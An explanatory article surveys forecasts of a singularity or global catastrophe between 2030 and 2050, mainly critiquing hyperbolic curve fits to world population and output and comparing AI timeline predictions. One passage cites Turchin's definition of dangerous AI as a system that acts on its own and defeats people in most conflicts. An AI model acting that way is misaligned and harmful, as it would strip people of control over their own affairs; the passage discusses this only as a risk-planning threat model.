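# Forecasts of a singularity or global catastrophe between 2030 and 2050

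## The forecasts, their dates and the terms they use

Since 1960, researchers in several fields have published dates for a coming break in human history, many of them between 2025 and 2050. Some researchers fitted curves to the growth of world population or the world economy. Others measured how quickly the major turning points of evolution and history follow one another, extended trends in computing power, simulated the use of natural resources, or surveyed specialists. The predicted break is often the technological singularity, a supposed time when machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee or control. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had discussed accelerating technology in roughly these terms, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word from 1983 on. Other forecasts concern human-level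 AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, or a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity or ends civilisation.

There is no obvious reason why two thousand years of population estimates, a list of fossils and inventions, the price of computation and an opinion poll should all point to the same few decades. Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of "big history" (the joint study of cosmic, biological and human history), was impressed by the agreement. He wrote that researchers who extended the curve of evolution into the future had reached the "nearly unanimous" result that it turns vertical around the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev (2018) disputes this in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He writes that the physicist Alexander Panov was almost the only one of those researchers who had calculated a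 date, and that Panov's date was 2004. Some of the unanimity therefore comes from how the results were retold.

### Fifteen forecasts

The oldest well-known date comes from population data. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to world population since the time of Christ and found that it reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1976 the political scientist Rein Taagepera found a similar end point, 2005, in estimates of world economic output. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) combined population, world output and share prices to get 2052, give or take ten years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020), who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth model with random shocks to 12,000 years of world output and got a central date of 2047.

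A second group of dates comes from milestone lists, which date major turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. Panov took his 2004 date from such a list. Korotayev applied a different calculation to the same list and got 2027, then got 2029 from a list that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reprinted. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber measured history in human lifetimes and estimated that the intervals between great events converge "around 2040".

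Forecasts about machine intelligence are based on hardware trends or on judgement. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if machines overtook human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extrapolated computing power to forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The pooled answers give a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In July 2026, the list of artificial general intelligence (AGI) questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus showed a forecast date of October 2032 for the first general AI system.

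Two more forecasts concern catastrophe. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows, Randers and Behrens, 1972) simulated population, industry and resources on a computer. In its standard run, industrial output and then population start to fall by about the middle of this century. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) combines hardware trends, the growth of neural networks, expert polls, growth curves and a probabilistic argument about where in the history of AI research an observer is likely to live. Its author is Alexey Turchin, who researches existential risk, not Peter Turchin, the historian of political instability.

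In order of publication, with t* standing for the year in which a fitted growth formula reaches infinity:

| Author | Made | Method | Event | Date | Kind of date | In 2030–2050? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Curve fitted to population | Population reaches infinity in the formula | 2026 | t* | No |
| Meadows and colleagues | 1972 | Simulation of resources and industry | Decline of industry and population | By about 2050 | Turning point in a simulation | Partly |
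| Taagepera | 1976 | Curve fitted to world output | Output reaches infinity in the formula | 2005 | t* | No |
| Vinge | 1993 | Judgement from hardware trend | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Range | No, except its last year |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Curves fitted to population, output and share prices | Abrupt change to a new regime | 2052 ± 10 | t* | Partly |
| Panov | 2003 | Milestone list | Limit of accelerating evolution | 2004 | t* | No |
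| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing power | Human-level AI | 2029 | Point forecast | No |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing power | Technological singularity | 2045 | Point forecast | Yes |
| Schmidhuber | 2007 | Milestone list | Intervals between great events shrink to zero | About 2040 | t* | Yes |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Panov's milestone list | Slowdown of evolution | 2027 | t* | No |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Modis's milestone list | Slowdown of evolution | 2029 | t* | No |
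| Roodman | 2020 | Growth model with random shocks | World output reaches infinity in the model | 2047 | Median of t* | Yes |
| Turchin | 2021 | Several sources combined | AI able to cause a global catastrophe | Before 2030 | Earliest plausible date | No |
| Grace and colleagues | 2024 | Survey of researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Median | Yes |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Forecasting platform | First general AI system | 2032 | Median | Yes |

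Five of the fifteen dates fall clearly between 2030 and 2050. Another five fall between 2026 and 2029, and two had passed by 2006. Older and less famous forecasts vary more widely. Korotayev mentions the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another, and Sergey Grinchenko, whose 2001 calculation put the singularity in 1981. Leaving out 1921, 1981, 2004 and 2005 would make the forecasts seem to agree more than they do.

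### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage each year, so it always takes the same time to double. A quantity that grows hyperbolically increases by a higher percentage as it gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and only this kind of growth can produce a t*.

Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 inhabitants in year 0 and 2,000 in year 100. The first grows exponentially, doubling every 100 years, so it has 4,000 inhabitants in year 200 and 8,000 in year 300. Its population always stays finite. The second grows hyperbolically, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so it reaches 4,000 in year 150 and 8,000 in year 175. Its doubling times, 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …, add up to 200 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings before year 200 and an infinite population in that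 year.

In symbols, the exponential town grows at a rate proportional to its size N, and the hyperbolic town at a rate proportional to N². The solution for the hyperbolic town is

N = C / (t* − t)

with C = 200,000 and t* = 200. Its growth rate is 0.5% a year at the start, 1% in year 100 and 4% in year 175, while the exponential town stays at about 0.7% throughout.

The year t* is the formula's singularity date, when it reaches a mathematical singularity, a point at which its value becomes infinite. The formula cannot describe the world all the way up to t*, because real towns run out of land, food or parents well before then. Johansen and Sornette show that t* is finite if the percentage growth rate rises with any positive power of size, however small. Anyone who fits a curve of this family to growing data will therefore get a singularity date, and the data determine only which year it is.

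World population grew hyperbolically for a long time, taking less time to double as it got larger. In the figures Johansen and Sornette use, it took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to double from one billion to two billion (1804 to 1927), and 47 years to double again to four billion (1927 to 1974).

On a chart where every tenfold increase takes up the same height, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth curves upward. The hyperbolic curve becomes straight only if the horizontal axis is scaled the same way, with 1,000, 100 and 10 years before t* spaced equally. Roodman plots world output this way, with t* set at 2047, and the points lie close to a straight line.

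The distinction matters for Kurzweil, who calls the acceleration in his milestone charts exponential. Korotayev refitted one of those charts and found that a hyperbola describes it almost perfectly and an exponential curve does not. He also objects, correctly, that an exponential curve has no singularity, so Kurzweil's 2045 cannot be a t*. It is the year in which his curve of computing power passes a level he considers decisive, and a different level would move the date.

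### Kinds of date

A t* is a property of a curve and has no probability attached. Its author may well think that nothing will happen in that year. A median date states a belief, because it is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Roodman's 2047 combines the two. In his model chance can hasten or delay growth, so t* varies between possible futures, and in half of them growth explodes before 2047. Roodman gives that median a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, from 2031 to 2063. The range expresses the uncertainty of the estimated median, not the span in which growth explodes in 95% of the futures. He notes that the spread of the 10,000 simulated futures he plots reflects the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

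People who plan for danger have reason to ask instead for the earliest plausible date, by which the chance reaches a small threshold such as 5% or 10%. Turchin compares the problem to maintaining a bridge, where the keepers need to know how soon it could fail and the average time to collapse is of little use. He argues that safety work on AI timed to be ready at the median date comes too late in half of all cases. His "before 2030" is the date by which he puts the chance of dangerous AI at 10%. He suggests that preparation should already be complete when the risk reaches 5%, which gives an earlier date.

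The same forecaster's 10% date and 50% date can be decades apart. In a 2009 poll that Turchin cites, experts gave AI capable of Nobel-level science a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2045. These two dates are compatible, and Turchin's "before 2030" should not be counted as support for 2045 or as evidence against it. If the 10% year passes without the event, the forecast is not refuted, because the forecaster thought that outcome most likely, whereas a formula that gives a t* is wrong if the quantity is still finite after that date.

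Some authors mix forecasts extrapolated from a curve with personal estimates. Turchin averages four "hyperbolic" predictions, those of von Foerster, Vinge, Panov and Schmidhuber, and gets 2030 after updating some of them with recent data, compared with 2019 to 2025 before the update. Vinge's prediction does not belong in this average because he did not fit a hyperbola. He gave a range of years and said he would be surprised if the event fell outside it.

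### What is supposed to happen

Forecasts can give the same date for different events. Korotayev remarks that his t* of 2029 is identical to a date that Kurzweil had recently proposed, but according to a footnote in the same article, that date was Kurzweil's estimate of when people will become immortal. Korotayev's curve, which runs through the origin of the Milky Way, the first mammals and the steam engine, has no evident bearing on life expectancy, so the shared year is weak support for either claim.

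For Kurzweil, the singularity is a merger of human minds with machines that enormously increases intelligence. Korotayev, by contrast, takes his t* to mark the end of an old pattern of acceleration, after which the pace of change falls for a long time. He believes that the fall began decades before 2027, and his evidence is population growth, which stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s. Johansen and Sornette are less definite. They treat the infinite value as an idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime, which the limits of a finite planet smooth in practice, and they think humanity may already have entered the transition. Roodman thinks that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could end in an economic explosion or in an implosion caused by environmental damage or AI.

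Turchin writes about catastrophe, with human extinction as the worst case. He defines dangerous AI as a system that acts on its own and defeats people in most conflicts, a system that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or a state that has combined AI with surveillance and nuclear arms. He expects trouble before any singularity because wars and accidents become more likely as change speeds up, so the catastrophe might come several years before t*. In 2010, by contrast, Vinge called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future.

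In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber doubted whether there was an event. He asks whether the shrinking intervals might merely reflect that people remember recent decades in more detail than remote ones.

The press has been less careful than most of the forecasters. In 1960, fifteen days after von Foerster and his colleagues published their article, the magazine Science News covered it under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. Their formula relates population to time and does not deal with annihilation. They did not expect an infinite population, and Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke.

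People have since used the word "singularity" even more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity and that the transition was one long exponential without a decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Altman's version has no t* and no single event that anyone could use to check the date.

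Kurzweil and Korotayev have both attached the year 2029 to their forecasts, but the forecasts contradict each other. Kurzweil's requires technological change to keep accelerating through the 2030s and into the 2040s, while Korotayev holds that the acceleration is over.

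## World population extrapolated to infinity

The population formula of 1960, the simplest of these forecasts, predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). In the 1970s and 1980s, however, the formula came closer to the real numbers than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

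### How the formula works

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the time of Christ and 1958. Their references include two encyclopaedias, the World Almanac, a *Harper's Book of Facts* from 1906, a League of Nations yearbook and a United Nations bulletin. They left out estimates that seemed to be copied from one another, so that no guess would count twice.

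Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until food and space run short, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people differ from flies because they can communicate. In their terms, borrowed from game theory, animals that cannot communicate compete with one another, while people form coalitions until humanity as a whole plays a single game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hazards, so a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate. (Economists have a related argument, in which more people produce more inventions.)

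To turn this into mathematics, let N be the population and *a* its growth rate, births minus deaths per person per year, so that dN/dt = aN. The three authors supposed that *a* rises with some power of N, which they wrote as 1/k, and let the data determine k. The best fit was k = 0.990, give or take 0.009. That is so close to 1 that the growth rate is practically proportional to the population, as in the hyperbolic town, and the equation becomes

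dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² gives 1/C on the right. The left side is then the rate at which the reciprocal 1/N falls, so

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

The reciprocal therefore loses the same amount every year. Plotted against time it is a falling straight line, and a falling straight line must reach zero in some year t*. Counting back from that year,

1/N = (t* − t)/C, and so N = C/(t* − t)

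The growth rate, N/C, is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is 2% a year with fifty years left.

With its fitted exponent, the 1960 formula was N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99. It typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which was too wide to justify naming a specific day. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 0.87 of a year ends in mid-November. Two decimal places leave about four days to choose from, including a Friday the 13th that is also von Foerster's birthday.

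The authors were more confident about the decade. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed that their own forecast was accurate to about ten years, because they had to extend the curve by only 4% beyond their last observation. That percentage makes the method look more reliable than it is, because the last 4% of the time contains almost all of the growth, including the whole climb from about three billion to infinity.

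### What the authors meant, and the letters they received

According to the article's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) explained that von Foerster was using the equation to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. But the talk of annihilation in the press did have a basis in the article, which defines doomsday as the date on which N goes to infinity and "the clever population annihilates itself".

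The article addressed a dispute between pessimists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who expected famine, and optimists, who expected technology to keep food production in step with population. Von Foerster and his students agreed with the optimists about food but drew a worse conclusion, that if a population could always feed itself, nothing would stop its growth. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring births down to the level of deaths. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and they mentioned heavier taxes on larger families as one proposal.

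Readers were not sure how seriously to take the paper. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961 and the authors' 1962 reply, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Critics objected that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster was also confused by one of the letters. *Science* sent it to him before publication, and he took it for an attack and wrote a withering answer. When he learned that the letter was a joke, he had to rewrite his answer in a hurry. MacEachern adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about population again.

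As the critics pointed out, the formula eventually requires people to reproduce faster than they can. One year before t*, it has the population doubling within twelve months, which would require every woman and girl on Earth to bear two children that year and nobody to die. In 1960 it was not known how long before t* the equation would fail.

### The curve and the count

Korotayev uses a rounded version of the formula, with the exponent set to 1 and the population in millions:

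N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

This gives 215,000 / 67, or 3.2 billion, for 1960; 215,000 / 27, or 8.0 billion, for 2000; and 215,000 / 2, or 107.5 billion, for 2025. The table compares these values with the 1960 formula's values for the middle of each year and with rounded UN estimates of the actual population, all in billions.

| Year | Korotayev's rounded formula | Formula of 1960 | Actual population |
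|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 107.5 | 131 | 8.2 |

Two later articles in *Science* examined whether doomsday was on schedule. When James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* appeared in 1975, world population was about 12% above the 3.6 billion given by the 1960 formula. When Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in 1987, population was still ahead, but only by about 7%. The lead disappeared around the end of 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the curve in 1994, his half-way point between the formula's publication and doomsday, while IBTimes UK has it falling behind from about 1993. These accounts hardly conflict, because the formula and the UN estimates both give about 5.6 billion at the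 half-way point.

This late crossing makes the formula look more accurate than it was. Total population is the sum of all earlier growth, so a change shows up much sooner in the growth rate. According to IBTimes UK, the world's growth rate peaked in 1963 at about 2.3% a year. A hyperbola that ends in 2027 requires only 1.6% in 1963, which is why population ran ahead of the 1960 formula. The required rate then rises to 1.9% in 1975, 2.7% in 1990 and 50% in 2025, while the actual rate fell to about 1.9% by 1975 and is now below 1%. Growth therefore left the hyperbolic path in the first half of the 1970s, as Korotayev also finds, but the surplus from the 1960s hid the change in the total for another twenty years.

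The growth rate on a hyperbola is 1/(t* − t), so a single year's growth rate implies a singularity date, t*. The 1963 rate implies a t* of about 2006, the 1990 rate of about 1.7% implies one near 2050, and today's rate implies one after 2130. The implied date has receded faster than time has passed, which shows that growth is no longer hyperbolic. Fitting the curve to population data while growth was slowing can therefore be enough to produce a t* between 2030 and 2050.

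### Why growth slowed

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition. Death rates fell first, as healthcare, sanitation and nutrition improved and more children survived. Birth rates stayed high for some decades, and the gap between the two, which von Foerster saw "widening every minute", produced the population explosion. Then birth rates fell too. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual reasons: contraception, women's education and paid work, city life, and changing ideas about family size. According to UN figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now.

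The world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, so the cut that the three authors asked for has happened, mostly through parents' choices. Population still grows because the death rate has also fallen and because the large generations born earlier are having children.

The transition contradicts one step in the 1960 argument, where von Foerster and colleagues treated the growth rate *a* as a reflection of the standard of living. That was reasonable for most of history, because better-fed populations lost fewer children and grew faster. After the 1960s, however, living standards kept rising while *a* fell. Cooperation and technology may well have continued to make people more capable, as von Foerster and colleagues expected, but parents no longer responded by having larger families. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted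 the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody could have known it at the time.

An ecological analysis by Corey Bradshaw and his colleagues (2026) puts the turn in roughly the same period. They distinguish a phase in which growth speeds up as the population rises from a later one in which it slows as the population rises. Flinders University's summary of the study, *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), places the first phase before the 1950s.

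Forecasts for the rest of the century are finite. The UN's 2024 projections, summarised in AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80% chance of a peak this century. Ten years earlier it put the chance at 30%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Bradshaw's model, fitted only to the slowing phase, allows for 11.7 to 12.4 billion at some time between 2067 and 2076.

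### A new fit with a peak in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) predicts a much earlier peak in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He revisited von Foerster's question using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found four stages instead of von Foerster's one.

From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE his population curve is exponential and very slow. It takes 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, or nearly two thousand years to double. (The abstract of his article has 2,080 years instead of 2,800, apparently through transposed digits.) After 3000 BCE the growth rate begins to rise with population. The formula for this second stage adds a constant to von Foerster's term,

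dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

so growth is nearly exponential while N is small and nearly hyperbolic once N is large. This curve too has a singularity date, but a remote one, the year 3130. Had it continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

Around 1693 the data depart from that curve, and the yearly increase in population quadruples. A much steeper hyperbola, with t* in 2030, fits the data from then until 2000. Yakovenko finds t* by plotting 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into the straight line derived above, and extending that line to zero. After 2000 the points bend away from the line and stay above zero.

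He attributes the break around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. He argues that fuel allowed more people to live, and that more people extracted more fuel. The correlation is real and his explanation is plausible, but industrialisation also brought new medicine, crops and trade, and any of these could have accompanied the rise in both population and carbon dioxide. His second forecast, that yearly carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030, does not separately confirm the year, because he fixed the emissions curve to the same t* before fitting the rest of it.

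To describe the bend after 2000, Yakovenko replaces t* − t in the hyperbola with a quantity that cannot reach zero:

N = C / √((t* − t)² + τ²)

The curve is almost the same as the old hyperbola far from t*, but near t* the constant τ dominates and the curve rounds off into a peak at t*. With τ at 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

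This peak is doubtful because, by UN estimates, the world has already passed 8.23 billion, more than three years before the projected date, and is still adding roughly 70 million people a year. Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but on those figures the population would pass his peak only about a year later at most. His formula also has the growth rate peaking in 1998, at under 1.6% a year, when the real peak came 35 years earlier and was much higher. Although his curve lies close to the total population, it gets the history of growth wrong, which makes it a poor basis for predicting when growth will reach zero. The decline he projects is even harder to believe. The population would fall by about 75 million a year on average, but only about 60 million people now die each year, so deaths would have to rise even if births stopped altogether.

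Yakovenko allows that the peak might come a decade or two late and regards such a delay as tiny on the scale of history. It is tiny compared with the past twelve thousand years, but allowing for it amounts to giving up 2030 as the forecast date.

The year also depends on Yakovenko's choice of formula. Johansen and Sornette had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as singularity dates for population data up to 2000. Yakovenko reports that they found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to the exponent of 1 in a simple hyperbola. A small change in the exponent can therefore move the singularity date, t*, by a decade without making the fit much worse. Yakovenko rules out the two later dates because the square root in his formula cannot follow the data after 2000 unless t* comes early.

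Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist, had rounded off the same hyperbola in another way in 1996. He put the limit on the yearly increase:

dN/dt = C / ((t* − t)² + τ²)

Here t* is the year in which the world adds the most people. Afterwards population keeps rising, but ever more slowly, towards a permanent ceiling of πC/τ. For equal values of C and τ, that ceiling is about three times as high as Yakovenko's peak, and no decline follows. Kapitza first expected the largest yearly increase around 2007 and later moved it to 2000, but Yakovenko notes that it had already happened by then. Kapitza was right that growth would slow without a collapse. Michael Golosovsky's *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* reviews this family of models and compares the demographic transition to a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water. None of these formulas includes a birth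 rate or a reason for parents to want fewer children.

### How far back the hyperbola goes

Yakovenko's steep hyperbola spans about three centuries, but Kapitza and the economist Michael Kremer believed that hyperbolic growth went back a million years or more. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) covers the period from one million BC to 1990. Von Foerster and his students extended their formula backwards for amusement and got about 200,000 people a million years ago, which roughly agrees with the 125,000 at the start of Kremer's table. But the formula also gives a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

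The agreement does not hold in between. For 10,000 BCE, Korotayev's rounded formula gives 18 million people, four times the 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data. For the year 1 it gives 106 million, while Yakovenko's slow curve gives about 190 million and Johansen and Sornette use a figure of 300 million. A single hyperbola is therefore far too high for 10,000 BCE and too low for the year 1. Population seems to have grown faster than the hyperbola in the last millennia BCE and more slowly in the first millennium CE. The encyclopaedia article *Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population* describes the same change of pace and says that the explosive growth of recent centuries hides it.

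The ancient population figures are uncertain. Nobody counted the people of the Old Stone Age, so scholars multiply the area people probably occupied by the population density of more recent hunters and gatherers, and the result depends heavily on the density they assume. Some counts survive from the Roman and Chinese empires, but none exist for large parts of the world. The 1960 curve passes through 95 million at the time of Christ, less than a third of the 300 million in Johansen and Sornette. Since the curve stayed within about 7% of the 24 estimates it was based on, those must have included a far lower figure for that date than later scholars accept. An error of that size can make early growth look exponential or hyperbolic, so Yakovenko's first two stages are less certain than his formulas make them appear. The case against one hyperbola for all of human history is stronger, because such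 a curve would fit only if the estimates for 10,000 BCE and the year 1 were wrong in opposite directions.

A threefold error in the estimated population at the time of Christ barely changes the singularity date, because data from the most recent centuries determine where the line on the plot of 1/N crosses zero. Von Foerster's date of 2026 and Yakovenko's of 2030 are close because both men drew a line through the same period of accelerating growth, from about 1700 to the middle of the 20th century.

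## World economic output and the theory of accelerating growth

Population stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, but world output kept growing fast, and several researchers have used output instead to derive singularity dates. Economists also have a theory of why both quantities accelerated for so long. It offers an explanation for the 1960 population formula and its failure, and some people now use it to argue that AI could restart the acceleration.

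### People, ideas and output

The theory begins with a property of ideas that economists call non-rivalry. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at once, but any number of farmers can copy its design, and the design takes no more work to invent if a million people use it. A population twice as large contains about twice as many possible inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Better techniques let the same land feed more people, who then have more ideas.

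Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reduced this loop to a few equations. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land, which he fixes at 1:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the simple version population adjusts at once, so there are always as many people as technology can support:

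p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The remaining equation describes invention. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and existing technology helps inventors as much as it helps farmers, then

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

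(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with an economic meaning for its constant, and it makes population infinite after (1−α)/(g·p₀) years, where p₀ is the starting population. This result depends on population rising with output. If population is fixed, the same research equation gives technology a constant growth rate, so technology grows exponentially.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. The growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Starting from the 1960 population of three billion, that slope implies a singularity in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

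Growth was speeding up long before modern industry. It averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. But Kremer's slope fits recent centuries much better than ancient ones. Starting from his figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the simple equation with that slope gives about 5 million people in AD 1500, while his table lists 425 million. Early growth rates were so small that errors in predicting them barely affect the regression, but those errors compound over thousands of years. The data support the claim that larger populations grew faster, but not the use of a single constant for all of history.

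His other test uses regions that lost contact with one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have moved ahead. Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus, are these:

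| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and calendars, while the Tasmanians, by Kremer's account, lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If technology were unrelated to land area, the probability of this order arising by chance would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

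Those odds are stronger evidence against pure luck than against other causes. A larger territory also has more climates and more domesticable plants and animals, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model fits the quantities less well than the ranking. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer needs a slope more than six times the one from his population data, and even then the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. He suggests several explanations, including differences in land quality and flaws in the simple research equation.

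### Why the loop broke

In the full version of the model, population no longer adjusts immediately. Population can only grow so fast, but the growth needed to keep up with technology rises without limit, so income per person eventually starts to rise. Kremer assumes that at low incomes, more income means faster population growth. At high incomes, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines.

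What happens to output afterwards depends on how ideas build on one another. Kremer takes up a more general research equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention. When φ = 1, the model reduces to the simple one. When φ is below 1, technology grows at the rate g·p/A^(1−φ), which falls as technology advances unless the population keeps rising. If the population grows at a constant rate n, technology can grow steadily at the rate n/(1−φ), but if the population is constant, technological growth keeps slowing.

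Kremer argues that φ cannot be above 1, because technology would then have accelerated by itself. With φ = 4, for example, one doubling of technology would have made it grow eight times as fast, and it did not accelerate like that after 1945. He roughly estimates that φ = 2/5, using a version of the model in which large groups of inventors also help each other.

Tom Davidson, a former colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models with diminishing returns to research can describe both a hyperbolic past and a roughly exponential present. They fit the fact that growth has not increased since 1880, and they still produce faster-than-exponential growth wherever more output leads to more people. According to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), world output was growing at 2.7% a year by 2014,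 and the rate was settling towards a constant.

### Dates from world output

Taagepera published his date in a short 1976 article, *Crisis Around 2005 A.D.?*, with a model in which technology and population speed up each other's growth. Korotayev's group later fitted a squared hyperbola, C/(t* − t)², to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1973, and got about the same year for t*. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) explains that the hyperbola is squared because income per person above subsistence rose along with population, so the total surplus rose with population squared.

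On a squared hyperbola, the growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left until t*, the date at which output becomes infinite. In Maddison's figures, world output grew by about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973. That rate implies 41 years left from the middle of the period, which puts t* at about 2002, so the post-war boom is enough to produce the group's date. By the same formula, the 2.7% growth of 2014 implies 2088. The theory is also applied inconsistently. If output is proportional to population squared, both must become infinite in the same year, yet the group's population curve does so in 2027, some two decades after its output curve. That gap is a fair indication of how uncertain the dates are.

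The date of 2052 ± 10 in Johansen and Sornette owes less to economic output than their abstract suggests. They obtained it by fitting world population with a power law, a curve of the hyperbolic family, on which they superimposed oscillations that get shorter as t* approaches. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the same United Nations series, leaving out a few early or late points each time. Seven versions roughly agreed, and the one that stopped in 1970 did not. The ten-year margin is the spread among these overlapping versions. It does not cover the choice of formula, which matters more:

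| Data | Formula | t* |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Power law | 2078 |
| World population | Power law with oscillations, best fit | 2056 |
| World population | Power law with oscillations, second solution | 2079 |
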